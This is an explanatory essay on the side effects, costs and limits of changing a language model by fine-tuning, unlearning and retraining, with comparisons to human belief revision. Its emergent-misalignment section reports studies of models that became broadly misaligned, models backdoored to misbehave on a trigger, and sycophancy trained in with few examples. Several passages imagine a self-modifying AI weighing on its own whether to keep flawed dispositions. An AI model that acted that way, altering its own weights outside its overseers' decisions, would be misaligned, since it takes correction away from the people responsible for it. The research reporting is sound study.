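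Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan from Italy towards Greece, because the model represents the two places similarly. Using an identifier instead of the name gives the same push towards Greece, but has very little effect on the answer for Milan. The account predicts which changes will do more damage, but not how much.

In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the typical disturbance to an old fact grows with the square root of the number of new facts, if their average overlap with it stays the same. They trained on thousands of facts together, so applying the formula to small corrections made one after another is an extrapolation. If it holds, a hundred times as many corrections would disturb the old fact ten times as much. The model keeps answering correctly until the disturbance exceeds its margin, which is the gap between its scores for the right answer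 and the runner-up. A long series of corrections could therefore seem harmless at first and then start to cause wrong answers, beginning with the facts that have the smallest margins.

An AI that cared only about truth could still have reason to keep a false belief if correcting it would damage true ones. Suppose the correction would spoil 0.01% of the AI's 100,000 true beliefs. It would lose ten true beliefs to gain one. Saved effort can't provide this kind of reason because, as Harman's critics object, it has nothing to do with truth. The damage gives the AI a reason to leave the false belief in its weights, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true.

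### When a narrow change has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to the training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, or gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful in such ways, compared with none of the original model's. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

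Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

Not every model reacts this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models, training each one twice. Only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Llama-3.1-70B, which is about the size of the example network, became misaligned in one of its two runs. According to the same paper, GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

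Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early usually prevented misalignment. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last point before it appeared, but one had learned only 75%. Betley and colleagues had been more doubtful about early stopping, because the model they followed kept improving at the task after its misalignment began. The two results are compatible, because stopping early can prevent misalignment and still leave part of the task unlearned.

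Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment depends much more on the training data than some researchers imply when they explain it as the model taking on an evil persona. Before any harmful training, they measured how close the model's internal activity on each of 822 questions was to its activity on the training examples. After training, the model gave its most harmful answers to the closest questions. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. They averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best fit, so predictions for a single question would be less reliable.

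Models simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Changing the format of the examples, by turning bad advice into code or insecure code into advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

A fix that works on one model can harm another. In a model trained on bad medical advice, Li, Dai and colleagues found a direction in its internal activity that was associated with misaligned answers. Removing that direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code raised that model's share to 15.3%. An AI that copied a fix for hedging from a similar system would therefore have to test it again on itself.

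Other evidence points to shared causes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Deleting weights linked to one kind of advice before fine-tuning often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. But all three data sets consist of advice, and Li, Dai and colleagues also found similar directions for medical and financial advice. The weights behind misalignment may therefore be shared only among similar kinds of training.

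Broad effects are especially worrying in a model that scores other models' answers during fine-tuning. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 harmful comparisons from one field were enough to reverse such a model's preferences in seven others. A developer who used that model to train the hedging AI could pass the reversed preferences on to it.

### Why a narrow change can be harder to learn

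A developer who wants to avoid broad effects may have trouble finding a narrower solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a result from Soligo and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*: by measures of efficiency and stability, general misalignment was much easier to reach than misalignment confined to the training topic. Zhang and colleagues also searched for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while a model learned risky financial advice. No schedule meaningfully improved behavior on other topics without fitting the training data less well. They tested only one model and one data set, so their result does not rule out other methods.

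A network with two weights shows why a broad change can be the easier one. Suppose the first weight, c, sets the AI's confidence on every topic, and the second, s, adds confidence only on settled facts:

- confidence on a settled fact = c + s
- confidence on a doubtful question = c

Suppose an AI's confidence on settled facts should rise by 1 while its confidence on doubtful questions stays the same. Weight c affects confidence on both, and weight s affects only confidence on settled facts. If the AI is trained only on settled facts, the loss has the same slope in both weights, so gradient descent reaches a broad solution that raises each by 0.5. The increase in c also raises confidence on doubtful questions by 0.5. A narrow solution would avoid this by raising s by 1 and leaving c unchanged. But it fits the training examples no better, and it moves the weights a distance of 1, compared with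 about 0.71 for the broad solution.

Training the AI to say plainly that water boils at 100 °C could also make it overconfident about a doubtful diagnosis. To prevent this, the training set would need doubtful cases with suitably cautious answers. The AI would have to work out where caution is appropriate before training itself, so a precise change would take more work than a general increase in confidence.

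### Preventing the damage

The most direct protection is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. In the first row of the interference table, A's gradient was (3, 1) and B's was (−2, 1). Training on both tasks uses the sum of their gradients, (1, 2). A step of 0.1 leaves B's loss unchanged, because (1, 2) · (−2, 1) = 0. It lowers A's loss by 0.5 instead of 1, so protecting translation halves the progress on hedging.

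Replay can also limit emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples to cause the effect. A developer who has kept the training text can replay any part of it, but an AI that has only its weights cannot.

When the old data are missing, another approach is to penalize changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method of this kind, adds a penalty to the loss for each weight:

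penalty = ½ × λ × importance × (change in the weight)²

A weight's importance measures how sensitive the network's old answers are to it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If two weights have importances of 8 and 0.5, moving the first adds 16 times as much penalty as moving the second by the same amount.

This did little in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with new facts. With various restrictions on the weights, including this one, accuracy on old facts ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation, which penalized the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning, worked much better. Accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. The likely reason is that this penalty depends on how a change affects the model's answers,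 whereas a penalty on weights depends only on which weights moved and how far.

For a habit like hedging, a simpler option may be to update only the attention weights, which move information between tokens. When Kaplan and colleagues tried this, the model learned the form of the task but almost none of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on old ones. In a more realistic test with 15,000 examples of following instructions, accuracy on old facts fell by 0.9 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 under ordinary fine-tuning, though the model's answers improved slightly less. That might be acceptable when the goal is to change an AI's style and not its knowledge.

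Some damage comes from the training rule. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained models mainly on Korean text and found that much of the forgetting occurred in the part of the network that scores each possible next token. Training pushes down the scores of tokens that never appear in the new text. Each push is tiny, but Adam, a common training rule, divides each push by its usual size, so a tiny but steady push becomes a full step.

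Adam also adds a small constant, ε, to the number it divides by. If the usual slope is one millionth, the standard ε of 0.00000001 leaves the step at 99% of its full size. Raising ε to 0.0001 cuts the step to about 1%. Raising it only for this part of the network removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. In one setting, combining this with replay removed 80%. For ordinary English instructions the benefit was only 6% to 15%, so it would probably help little with hedging.

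Han and colleagues could also rank the risk before training by measuring what share of the tokens in the old text were rare in the new text. For a model with 410 million weights, that share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order. The similarity between place names and the distance between questions also helped predict the damage before any weights changed. The AI can use measurements like these to reject some risky changes without training on them.

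### Repairing the damage afterwards

An AI that has kept a copy of its old weights can subtract them from the new ones to see exactly what training changed. Abro and Tahir propose a repair method that treats each table of changes as a sum of simpler patterns of different strengths. It keeps only the strong ones, on the theory that they carry the new skill and the weak ones are mostly noise. For a square table, the cut-off is about 2.9 times the median strength.

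This method used no training data and recovered 81% of the losses on tests where fine-tuning had hurt performance. It kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task and 73% of the incidental improvements from fine-tuning elsewhere. Averaging the old and new weights recovered 76% of the losses but kept only 56% of those improvements.

The AI cannot count on being able to repair the damage it does. When Han and colleagues edited the part of the network where most of the forgetting had occurred, they reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. This may not conflict with Abro and Tahir's results, because Han and colleagues trained mostly on a new language and edited only one part of the network, while Abro and Tahir used ordinary English tasks and filtered changes in many tables.

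A developer could also leave the changed weights alone and add a correction beside them. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates small side networks, about 0.13% of the size of the main one, that adjust the model's output on general questions and stay mostly inactive on the specialized task. In the paper's main comparison, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' general score and kept 99.5% of their specialized score. The 93.4% is a share of the original score, not the share of the damage that was repaired. The method needs other fine-tuned versions of the same model to learn from.

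The most reliable repair is to restore the old copy, which undoes the change and all the damage it did. People have no equivalent, so an AI with a saved copy can try riskier experiments than a person could, provided that it detects the damage.

Damage from a change can be difficult to detect. If one request in 10,000 depends on a rare skill, a test with 1,000 random requests has only about a 10% chance of including even one such request. Betley and colleagues trained models that behaved badly only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. They also found that asking for answers as code exposed misalignment in models that had first seemed unaffected. A change can therefore pass the usual tests and still do damage, and the AI has no reason to restore the earlier copy while that damage goes unnoticed.

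### How people learn without overwriting

Human brains also spread each memory across many connections between neurons, and each connection contributes to many memories. So we might expect people to suffer the same kind of damage.

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested about 300 people and an equal number of simple networks. Each learned where six plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. The winter location was always the same angle from the summer one, for instance 120° clockwise. They then learned a second task with six new plants. The angle stayed the same for one group, changed by 30° for another, and changed by 180° for a third. All of them then returned to the first six plants.

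The networks kept the old rule after a change of 180°, but after a change of 30° they applied the new rule to the old plants and lost the old rule completely. The two similar tasks occupied the same space inside the networks, while the very different tasks occupied separate spaces at right angles. This fits the place-name results, where similarity also caused the damage. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* likewise reports that both brains and networks have trouble with tasks that are similar but not identical.

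People showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Of those whose angle changed by 30°, 47.5% used the new rule when they returned to the old plants. The researchers call these people lumpers and those who kept the old rule splitters. Lumpers adapted better to the second task, losing 6 points of accuracy at the switch compared with 21 for splitters. They were also better at working out a plant's winter location without having been told it, but worse at remembering individual summer locations.

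Interference thus seems to come with the ability to apply what was learned on one task to another. A network that kept everything separate would be safer to change, but it would lose some of that ability. The experiment showed that people are also subject to interference, but it was short and its networks had only two layers, so it provides little evidence of how much damage a change would do to a large language model.

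In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out the theory of complementary learning systems, a well-known explanation of why people usually keep old knowledge. According to the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records individual experiences and keeps similar ones apart. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which help it find what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays recent experiences, especially during sleep, so the neocortex can absorb them a little at a time, mixed with older material, without overwriting existing knowledge.

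The theory does not explain everything people do. When Holton and colleagues compared the splitters with several kinds of network, the splitters behaved more like networks that memorize each case separately than like networks that use replay. People also don't always benefit from mixing tasks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* analyzes an experiment in which people learned two rules for accepting or rejecting pictures of trees. Those who practiced one rule at a time did better on a later mixed test than those who practiced both together. An ordinary network trained on one rule at a time tends to forget the first.

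If the theory is broadly right, people can accept a new fact at once, and their brains integrate it with existing knowledge later. This gives them a built-in protection that a network's weights lack, and it may be why Harman hardly needed to consider whether changing one belief would damage others.

An AI can copy the arrangement by keeping notes outside its weights. The hedging AI could write itself an instruction not to hedge about settled facts, and read it before each answer. This would leave its weights, and every ability that depends on them, unchanged. If the instruction worked only some of the time, the answers that still had needless hedges would show which new examples to mix with many old ones in later fine-tuning.

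## The computing cost of a change, from small updates to retraining

Training an AI to stop hedging may take about a minute of one processor's time or several million hours, depending on the method. No single figure covers both, though people often speak of "the cost of retraining" as if one did. Anyone who argues that a habit takes too much computing to remove has to say which kind of change they mean and what it would achieve.

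### Counting the operations

As a rule, training takes about 6 × weights × tokens operations, where an operation is one multiplication or one addition. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, shows where the 6 comes from. For each weight and each token, the computer performs:

- two operations to run the network forwards (multiply the input by the weight and add the result to a total)
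- two to work out how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need
- two to work out the slope for the weight itself

Fully training the example network therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which is 1.5 million times fewer.

The rule leaves out the computation that attention layers use to compare tokens with one another. *ForgeTrain* (2026) counted every operation separately and found that this computation made up 18.8% of the total for a model with half a billion weights reading 4,096 tokens at a time. The share is smaller in wider networks, so the rule is good enough for comparing changes whose computing requirements differ by factors of thousands.

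Suppose a graphics processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Full training then takes 4.4 million processor-hours and costs about $9 million, while the fine-tuning takes three processor-hours and costs about $6.

The largest models cost much more to train. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the leading models of the time as having upwards of a trillion weights and training on tens of trillions of tokens. For one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly $170 million at the same assumed price. This estimate is too high for a network that uses only some of its weights for each token, and it leaves out salaries and failed runs.

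### Small updates

The change that requires the least computation leaves the weights alone. If the AI puts a 20-token instruction not to hedge before each question, the example network performs about 2.8 trillion extra operations per answer, which is negligible unless it gives very many answers.

Of the remaining methods, editing the weights directly takes the least computing. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes a well-known method that finds the layers on which a stored fact depends, then replaces the fact by adding one simple pattern to one table of weights. Hedging isn't a single fact, so there may be nothing for this method to replace.

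A low-rank update, usually called LoRA, is more widely applicable. Take a table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change each of them separately. A low-rank update freezes them all and trains two thin tables instead: B, with 8,192 rows and 32 columns, and A, with 32 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a full-sized table of changes, and the network uses

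new table = old table + γ × B × A

where γ is a fixed scaling number. The thin tables contain 524,288 numbers between them, less than 1% of the original 67 million. The price is that the changes have to follow a simple form. If B had one column and A had one row, every row of changes would be a multiple of the same list of numbers. The 32 in this example is the rank, which is how many such patterns the update can combine.

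A low-rank update takes slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. The network still has to run forwards, and the slopes still have to pass back through every layer, so the update avoids only the last pair of operations in the list above. For the example network and 10 million tokens, it takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. The saving in memory is larger. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model, while a low-rank update needs only slightly more than running it.

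In the company's experiments, low-rank updates learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized data sets, but fell behind when there was more to learn than the thin tables could hold. They learned more slowly when restricted to the attention weights, the same restriction that protected old facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave very different structures in the weights even when they perform equally well.

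A low-rank update appeals to a cautious AI mainly because it leaves the original weights unchanged. If the AI regrets the change, it can undo it by removing the added matrices.

### The smallest updates that change behavior

A few examples can be enough to give a model a new habit. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes using low-rank updates to train sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, into models with 7 to 20 billion weights. The training used about 20 examples, each repeated ten times. If each example had 500 tokens, the same procedure on the example network would take 2.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would run in 70 seconds on one processor and cost about four cents.

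Hedging, like sycophancy, is a way of answering rather than a body of knowledge, so a similarly small update might reduce it. But the update would probably need more than 20 examples, because some would have to show when caution is still right.

The number of trained values can be even smaller. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved the mathematical performance of a model with 7.6 billion weights by training 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes. Their method takes the strongest patterns already in each table of weights and mixes them using fixed random tables. The 13 numbers set how much of each mixture to add. Many weight tables share these numbers, so adjusting any one of them makes small changes to a huge number of weights.

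The model reached 91% on a set of school maths problems, which is the headline result, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The paper's text gives a starting score of 76%, while its table of results gives 88.2% for this model and 76% for a smaller one. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the average score on six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of that improvement.

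This worked only with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate written solutions, changing 13 numbers achieved much less. They suggest that a model trained by imitation has to absorb every detail of the examples, whereas a reward indicates only whether an answer was right. The model could probably also do most of the mathematics already and needed only a small change to use that ability. Similarly, an AI that hedges about the boiling point of water already has the answer.

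The number of values an update changes is a poor guide to how much computing it takes, or to how far behavior will change. For the tiny update trained on school maths problems, the model wrote four answers to each of 7,500 questions, three times over, for a total of 90,000 answers. At 300 tokens each, they would come to 27 million tokens, nearly three times as many as in the fine-tuning example.

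### From full fine-tuning to a new network

Full fine-tuning can change all 70 billion weights and costs about $6 for 10 million tokens at the assumed prices. It normally leaves most of the network's abilities in place, but undoing it requires a saved copy of the old weights.

The next step up, distillation, takes about a million times as much computation. A second network, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of the first, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it inherits from the teacher only what it learns from those outputs.

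Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) gave a reason to go to this trouble in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used three standard methods to stop it from predicting Korean well. All three appeared to work, but a little further training on Korean brought the ability back. One of the methods was representation misdirection, so it may have done little damage in Wybitul and colleagues' tests partly because it removed little.

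When Lee and colleagues distilled the altered models into new networks, the new networks kept their English ability but relearned Korean much more slowly than the altered models did. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model never trained on Korean.

Another of their experiments shows that the starting weights affect how fast a model learns. They trained the bilingual model and a fresh network to imitate a model that had seen only English, until the outputs of all three were almost identical. When they then trained the three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it far faster than the others, so its weights must still have contained something that its outputs had not shown.

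A version of the method that needs less computation adds noise to the altered model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. More noise removes more of the unwanted ability but makes the repair longer. Lee and colleagues found that, at the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered text and took 60–80% as many training steps. But each distillation step also requires running the teacher forwards, which raises the work from 6 operations per weight and token to 8. With the teacher included, the method would take between 80% and 107% of the operations for retraining, so it might not save any computation.

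The advantage of Lee and colleagues' method over retraining is that it needs less preparation. To retrain a network without a habit, a developer has to find and remove whatever in the training text produced it, and tracing methods are unreliable even for simple facts. Lee and colleagues needed labels for only 0.01% of the text. Their results were less clear for a model with 2 billion weights. It lost almost 5 points on a test of general knowledge, though they had repaired it with text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data.

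Retraining keeps none of the old weights, but it doesn't guarantee a different disposition. If the developer uses the same text and fine-tuning examples, the new network will probably hedge too.

The table gives approximate figures for the example network. The distillation rows assume that the student is trained on as much text as in retraining, or 60–80% as much for the noisy version.

| Change | Operations | Processor-hours | What it leaves in place |
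|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank update, 20 short examples seen ten times | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.02 | All the original weights |
| Low-rank update, 10 million tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | All the original weights |
| Full fine-tuning, 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | Slightly altered weights and most abilities |
| Noise followed by distillation | 5.0–6.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.5–4.7 million | A weakened copy of the old weights |
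| Retraining | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | The text and the code |
| Distillation into a fresh network | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 million | The teacher's behavior |

Changing a trained network costs either a few dollars or several million, with very few options in between. A developer could spend an intermediate amount by fine-tuning on more text or distilling into a smaller network, but the main choice is between adjusting the existing network and building another one. Expense is a much stronger argument against building a new network than against adjusting the existing one.

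### What counts as a revision

The methods that use little computing might not really revise anything. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained small networks, with 12.6 million weights, on sequences from an artificial grammar that had several interchangeable ways to write each symbol, much as English allows both "start" and "begin". They then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only half of these options.

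The deleted options soon fell from half of the networks' output to nearly zero. But when a deleted option appeared in the input, the networks still treated it as equivalent to the remaining options and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

Something similar happened with real languages. Researchers trained a network with about 34 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens of mixed English and French, then on English alone. The network almost stopped writing French long before step 100 of the English-only training, by which point it had seen about a thousandth as much text as in its first training. Its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that. If the researchers reintroduced French at step 100, the network recovered it almost immediately. From step 1,000 onwards, relearning French took nearly as long as for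 a network that had only ever seen English. In two larger models that write computer code, the researchers found this delay between losing the behavior and losing the internal representation only in some cases.

The two kinds of forgetting, suppression of the behavior and loss of the representations, have different causes. Suppression happens because the training examples consistently push the network away from the deleted options, and these pushes add up. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight that moves in the same direction for 10,000 steps travels about 0.1. Once the behavior has gone, the remaining updates come mostly from random variation between batches. These largely cancel out, so the weight typically moves only 0.001 in 10,000 steps. The representations decay through this slow drift. If this explanation is right, cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression take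 10 times as long and the loss of the representations 100 times as long. Experiments with three learning rates confirmed this pattern. Pulling the weights gently back towards their old values also preserved the representations.

Waiting for random drift would be a poor way to remove a specific habit, because drift can wear away anything else that the new examples don't exercise.

At step 100, the network has revised one disposition but not another. It no longer tends to write French, and that change is stable as long as its weights are frozen. But it still tends to relearn French readily once its weights can change again. Developers can ignore that tendency in a model that will never train again, but a self-modifying AI can't, because it expects to keep changing its weights.

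Suppressing the hedging is probably better than removing it anyway. The AI should still be able to understand "probably" in a doctor's letter and use it about a doubtful diagnosis, and erasing its representation of caution would remove both abilities. Removal is worth the extra computation mainly when the ability itself is dangerous and someone might try to restore it.

### When a suppressed habit returns

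Under Harman's get-back principle, people shouldn't give up a belief that they could rationally reinstate at once. The principle doesn't give a reason to keep a network's habit just because a little training could restore it. A habit that could easily return isn't necessarily worth having, and a smoker can have good reason to quit even if starting again would be easy.

It matters more whether the hedging is likely to return. The relearning tests retrained networks on exactly the material they had lost, but ordinary later training might contain little of it. The representation left in the weights may do no harm unless the developer's next round of fine-tuning would restore the hedging.

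If the AI kept relapsing, it could repeat the 10-million-token low-rank update more than two million times before using as much computation as one retraining.

### The cost of testing

A changed network needs testing, which can easily take more compute than the change itself. Running the network forwards takes 2 operations per weight per token, while training takes 6. Testing therefore takes a third as much compute per token as full fine-tuning, but it may need many more tokens.

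*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes low-rank updates that each took 20 to 75 minutes on one processor and made a model misbehave in a narrow area. To see how far the effect had spread, the researchers sampled 960 answers of up to 600 tokens from each model and had another model judge them. On the example network, generating 960 full-length answers would take 8.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, not counting the judging. That is 3% of the computation for a 10-million-token update, but nearly three times the computation for the 20-example update.

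Rare abilities take much more computation to check. Suppose again that one request in 10,000 depends on a certain skill. To have a 95% chance of including even one such request, the AI would have to sample about 30,000. At 1,000 tokens each, running them takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, as much as the full fine-tuning. But to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, the AI would need around 200 relevant requests, and therefore about two million random ones. Running those would take 67 times as much computation as the fine-tuning and cost about $400.

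If the AI knew which skill the update might have damaged, it could write 200 suitable questions and test the network on them for a few cents. Testing is expensive because the AI doesn't know where the damage might be. The amount of testing needed therefore depends less on the size of the update than on how many things the network does and how serious a failure would be.

Some of the testing happens before the AI has an update worth keeping. For each size of update, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random starting points, for 21 runs in total. *Scalpel and Brush* also compares its edits with random edits of the same size, and separately checks whether an edit improved the solution or only changed how the model writes the answer. Similarly, an AI that hedged less only because it gave shorter answers could score better without being clearer about what it knows.

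Testing a small update still takes far less computing than retraining the network. A retrained network would also need at least as much testing, because none of its behavior could be assumed in advance.

### How people respond to a retraction

People seem to change their minds with much less effort than it takes to change a neural network. Someone who hears that a shop has moved can correct the belief in a few seconds, from a single sentence. But corrections are often less complete than they appear.

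In a standard experiment, people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and later read that this was wrong. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, which reviews these experiments, people who have read the correction rely on the original explanation less than people who haven't, but often more than people who never read about the liquids. When asked what could have caused the explosions, some people who have read the correction still mention the liquids. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

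*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was a correlation with a magnitude of 0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

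Another meta-analysis, *Debunking*, with 6,878 participants, found a much larger remaining influence. Corrections had effects of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but the misinformation still had effects of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations afterwards. Its influence persisted more strongly when people had thought of reasons to support the false claim, as in the experiment on firefighters. Both analyses found that some influence remains after a correction, but their estimates are too far apart to give a reliable figure for how much usually does.

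Researchers also disagree about how well corrections of science misinformation work. Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which was not clearly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

One explanation of the continued influence effect is that people build a mental model of an event and then fail to update all of it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested this with 435 people, who read that a drug company had poisoned a river and later that there was no evidence for this. The retraction reduced agreement with the accusation on all nine questions about how they understood the event. The more a reader's understanding of the event still reflected the accusation just after the retraction,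 the more that reader agreed with it 45 minutes later.

The experiment also varied whether the sources were reliable. This affected people's later judgments only if they knew it before reading each claim. Those who learned afterwards that the accuser was an unreliable blogger did not discount the accusation. This supports the idea that the problem is in how people build and update their mental model, and not only in failing to remember the retraction. However, the theory could not explain some of the results.

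A suppressed habit in a network and a retracted claim in a person's memory both outlast a correction that takes little effort. The retracted claim continues to affect the person's judgments, whereas in Luo and colleagues' networks the deleted options had almost disappeared from the output, and the researchers had to look inside the networks or train them again to find what was left.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that debunking reduces people's false beliefs but doesn't eliminate them. A correction is more effective when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong, but no amount of effort can give a person a memory that never contained the claim. A developer can get something close to that for a network by retraining it, which takes about 1.5 million times as much computing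 as fine-tuning.

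## When keeping costs less than changing

Changing an AI's weights can cost a few dollars or several million, and it may cause no side damage or a great deal. Some of this expense and damage stays the same however many habits a training round corrects, some rises in proportion to the number of corrections, and some rises faster. A simple decision model with made-up numbers illustrates why this matters.

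### A training round with a fixed cost

Suppose that a training round costs a developer 100 units, whatever it changes. This covers collecting old examples for replay, testing the network for unexpected damage and putting the new version into use. Each disposition that the round corrects costs another 2, for writing the training examples, and gains 10 over the rest of the network's life. For n corrections,

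total = 10n − 2n − 100 = 8n − 100

Correcting the hedging alone gives −92, twelve such corrections give −4, and thirteen give +4. The hedging is therefore worth keeping until the AI has found twelve other faults like it. A more serious fault would justify a round by itself if correcting it gained more than 102.

This assumes that the AI already knows which dispositions are bad. Suppose instead that it has to inspect them, at a cost of 1 each, and that one in five is bad. Each inspection then gains 8/5 − 1 = 0.6 on average. The AI would have to inspect 167 dispositions to recover the fixed cost, and would find about 33 bad ones.

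If only one disposition in eight were bad, the benefit of inspecting one would, on average, exactly equal the effort it took. If fewer were bad, no number of inspections would be worthwhile. This supports Harman's default, since an AI whose training was mostly sound has little to gain from checking its unsupported dispositions one by one.

It can still choose which dispositions to check. Suppose a disposition has only a 1% chance of being bad, but correcting it would gain 1,000. Even if the correction needed its own training round, the inspection would be worth 0.01 × (1,000 − 102), or about 9, for a cost of 1.

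### When corrections add to one another's damage

Now suppose that each pair of corrections does some damage to the network's other abilities. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n corrections, so thirteen corrections make 78 pairs. The total becomes

total = 8n − (damage per pair) × n(n − 1)/2 − 100

| Corrections | No damage | 0.1 per pair | 0.5 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −92 | −92 | −92 |
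| 12 | −4 | −10.6 | −37 |
| 13 | 4 | −3.8 | −35 |
| 14 | 12 | 2.9 | −33.5 |
| 17 | 36 | 22.4 | −32 |
| 80 | 540 | 224 | −1,040 |
| 148 | 1,084 | −3.8 | −4,355 |

If each pair does 0.5 of damage, no number of corrections produces a net gain. The seventeenth correction gains 8 after its own cost, but it also forms 16 new pairs, whose damage cancels that gain. The total before the fixed cost therefore never exceeds 68, which is too little to cover it. If each pair does 0.1 of damage, fourteen corrections produce a net gain, eighty give the best result, and 148 produce a net loss. A net gain is possible only when the damage per pair is below one third.

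Two corrections can do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone, because loss can rise faster the further a weight moves. Suppose an ability's loss rises by the square of a weight's distance from its best value. Two corrections that each move the same weight by 0.1 in the same direction would each raise the loss by 0.01 if made alone. Together they would move the weight by 0.2 and raise the loss by 0.04, which is 0.02 more than the sum of their separate effects. There would be no extra loss if they moved different weights, and they would cancel out if they moved the same weight in opposite directions.

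Pair damage therefore builds up when corrections push the network in similar directions. If the directions are unrelated, total damage grows only in proportion to the number of corrections. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for new facts suggests this second pattern, because the typical disturbance it predicts grows with the square root of the number of facts, so the square of the disturbance grows in proportion to that number. In the decision model, steady damage of 3 per correction would reduce the gain from 8 to 5, and making 21 corrections would be worthwhile.

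A high fixed cost is a reason to revise rarely and correct many dispositions at once, but not to leave them alone permanently. If each correction is worth more than its own added cost, leaving them alone permanently is justified only if the damage from revising grows faster than the number of corrections.

### How long to wait

While the AI waits for enough faults to fill a round, those faults go on doing harm. Suppose that it finds one a month and that each does 0.5 of harm a month until a round removes it. With a round every T months, the average monthly cost is

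100/T + 0.5 × T/2

The first part is the fixed cost divided by T, the number of months between rounds. The second is the harm from uncorrected faults, of which there are T/2 on average. The total is lowest, at 10 a month, when T is 20. If the fixed cost fell to 25, the best interval would be 10 months.

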